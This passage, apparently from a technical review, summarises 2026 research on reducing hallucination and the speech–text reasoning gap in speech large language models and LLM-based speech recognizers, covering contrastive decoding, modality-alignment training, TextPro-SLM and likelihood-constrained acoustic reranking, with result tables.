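| Popular | 51.3% (20.5%) | 51.3% (12.1%) | 57.5% (46.4%) |
| Adversarial | 50.1% (20.2%) | 51.3% (11.4%) | 53.1% (37.1%) |

An accuracy near 50% with an F1 near 20% suggests that the model gave the same answer to most questions. On the popular and adversarial versions, contrastive decoding lowered F1 further and hardly changed accuracy, so it probably made the model give that answer even more often. Contrastive decoding subtracts the model's expectation, which doesn't help much if the remaining signal can't distinguish present sounds from absent ones.

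LIME did better, which again suggests that the model had been underusing the recording. In a separate check on 100 clips, it raised the estimated contribution of the sound from 34% to 42%. But accuracy on the adversarial version reached only 53%, so some of the errors may come from failing to recognize the sounds at all. LIME also requires a lot of computation because it repeats an optimization before each token of the answer. The yes/no questions test for hallucination about the contents of recordings, but they do not involve noisy or accented spoken questions.

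### Bringing speech closer to text

*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a training method that uses a model's answers to typed questions to guide its answers to spoken ones. During training, the model answers each question four times from text and four times from synthesized speech. It earns a reward for correct answers in the required format. For a spoken question, it earns a larger reward if the answer's meaning and the model's internal states resemble those of a correct answer to the typed version.

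Training raised Phi-4-MM's spoken score across two multiple-choice tests from 63.23% to 79.80%, above its original typed score of 78.39%. (Phi-4-MM is an internal Microsoft model, larger than the public Phi-4-Multimodal.) Training also raised the typed score, to 83.82%, so a gap of 4.0 points between speech and text remained, down from 15.2.

The researchers kept the audio encoder and the connector fixed, so the model received the same representation of the sound before and after training. Its word error rate in transcription barely changed, from 4.16% to 4.20%. The gain therefore probably did not come from better speech recognition.

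A comparison with simpler remedies shows that much of the gain had little to do with matching speech to text. The figures in this comparison come from a second scoring of the same tests and differ slightly from those above.

| Version of Phi-4-MM | Spoken | Typed | Speech–text gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 78.1% | 14.9 points |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 70.1% | 78.5% | 8.4 points |
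| Trained on typed questions only | 76.9% | 83.8% | 6.9 points |
| Full method | 79.6% | 83.6% | 4.0 points |

Training on typed questions alone raised the score on spoken questions by 13.7 points, and the full method raised it by only 2.7 more. Many of the original errors on spoken questions must have come from how the model reasoned or presented its answer, since training without any speech fixed them. The tests did not distinguish between invented answers, refusals and reasoning errors.

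Wang and colleagues also tested on SD-QA, which has real speakers with varied accents. The spoken score rose from 39.42% to 41.95% and the typed score from 41.77% to 44.30%. The model improved by 2.53 points on both, so the gap between speech and text stayed at 2.35 points. The scores are averages over accents, and the result includes no noise test.

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how speech enters the backbone. Its model, TextPro-SLM, receives a single vector that summarizes how the person spoke, followed by a transcript from a modified version of Whisper. The backbone therefore receives nearly the same input as for a typed question. It learns to match the original text model's answers to the same transcripts.

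They report the smallest speech–text gap among the models they compared, with backbones of both 3 and 7 billion parameters, after training them on only about 1,000 hours of audio. This suggests that part of the usual loss arises because a backbone has trouble using sound vectors, even if it would understand the same words in writing. The method is less promising as a remedy for mishearing. If Whisper writes "snowball" for "snowboard", the summary vector is unlikely to restore the right word, because it averages over the whole question.

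Even with clean questions, the speech recognizer Whisper became less stable when it transcribed a question together with its answer options, so Cui and colleagues trained it on synthesized examples of that format. Their main results cover correct answers and the recognition of traits such as emotion and age. We can't tell from a small gap on those tests whether the model abstains when a noisy transcript lacks the key word.

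### Choosing words that fit the sound

Recognizers built on language models sometimes translate a sentence that mixes Chinese and English, follow a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, repeat a phrase or leave out most of the speech. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct these failures one token at a time instead of choosing between finished transcripts.

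At each step, the method shortlists tokens that are at least 55% as probable as the recognizer's first choice. If the first choice has a probability of 40%, a token at 25% makes the list and one at 15% does not. The method then averages the audio vectors the model is attending to, scores the shortlisted tokens against that average using the model's own output matrix, and picks the best match. This takes little extra computation and no training.

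Across four recognizers, the method removed 39% to 57% of the failures that an automatic detector found. On ordinary clean speech, it changed word error rates by about 0.1 percentage points or less. In Qwen3-ASR, the shortlist held 1.08 tokens on average, and the method changed only 4% of the choices. Apparently, a few near ties between tokens were enough to make a transcript fail.

Removing a hallucination often did not produce the right words. When Kuang and colleagues compared 3,997 cases with the true text, 28.8% were now faithful transcripts, 52.0% were ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still hallucinations. The share of faithful transcripts was 51.5% for synthesized speech and 17.3% for the set based on real recordings.

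One comparison helps to separate the influence of the sound from that of expectation. The researchers chose between tokens on the same shortlist by comparing the model's own layers instead of using the separate sound score. This removed 46.0% of the failures in Qwen3-ASR, compared with 53.1% for the sound score. Most of the benefit may therefore come from leaving the original path when tokens are nearly tied, and less of it from a better match to the audio.

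In the other comparison, they dropped the shortlist and used the sound score to choose from the whole vocabulary. The word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points. The sound score was only a rough measure, but even an ideal listener would still use prior expectations about which words are likely. Although those expectations cause some hallucinations, a recognizer that ignored them would be useless.

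The researchers chose test cases that the recognizers had already transcribed incorrectly, and they did not test noise or accents separately. They also did not pass the corrected transcripts to a model that answers questions.
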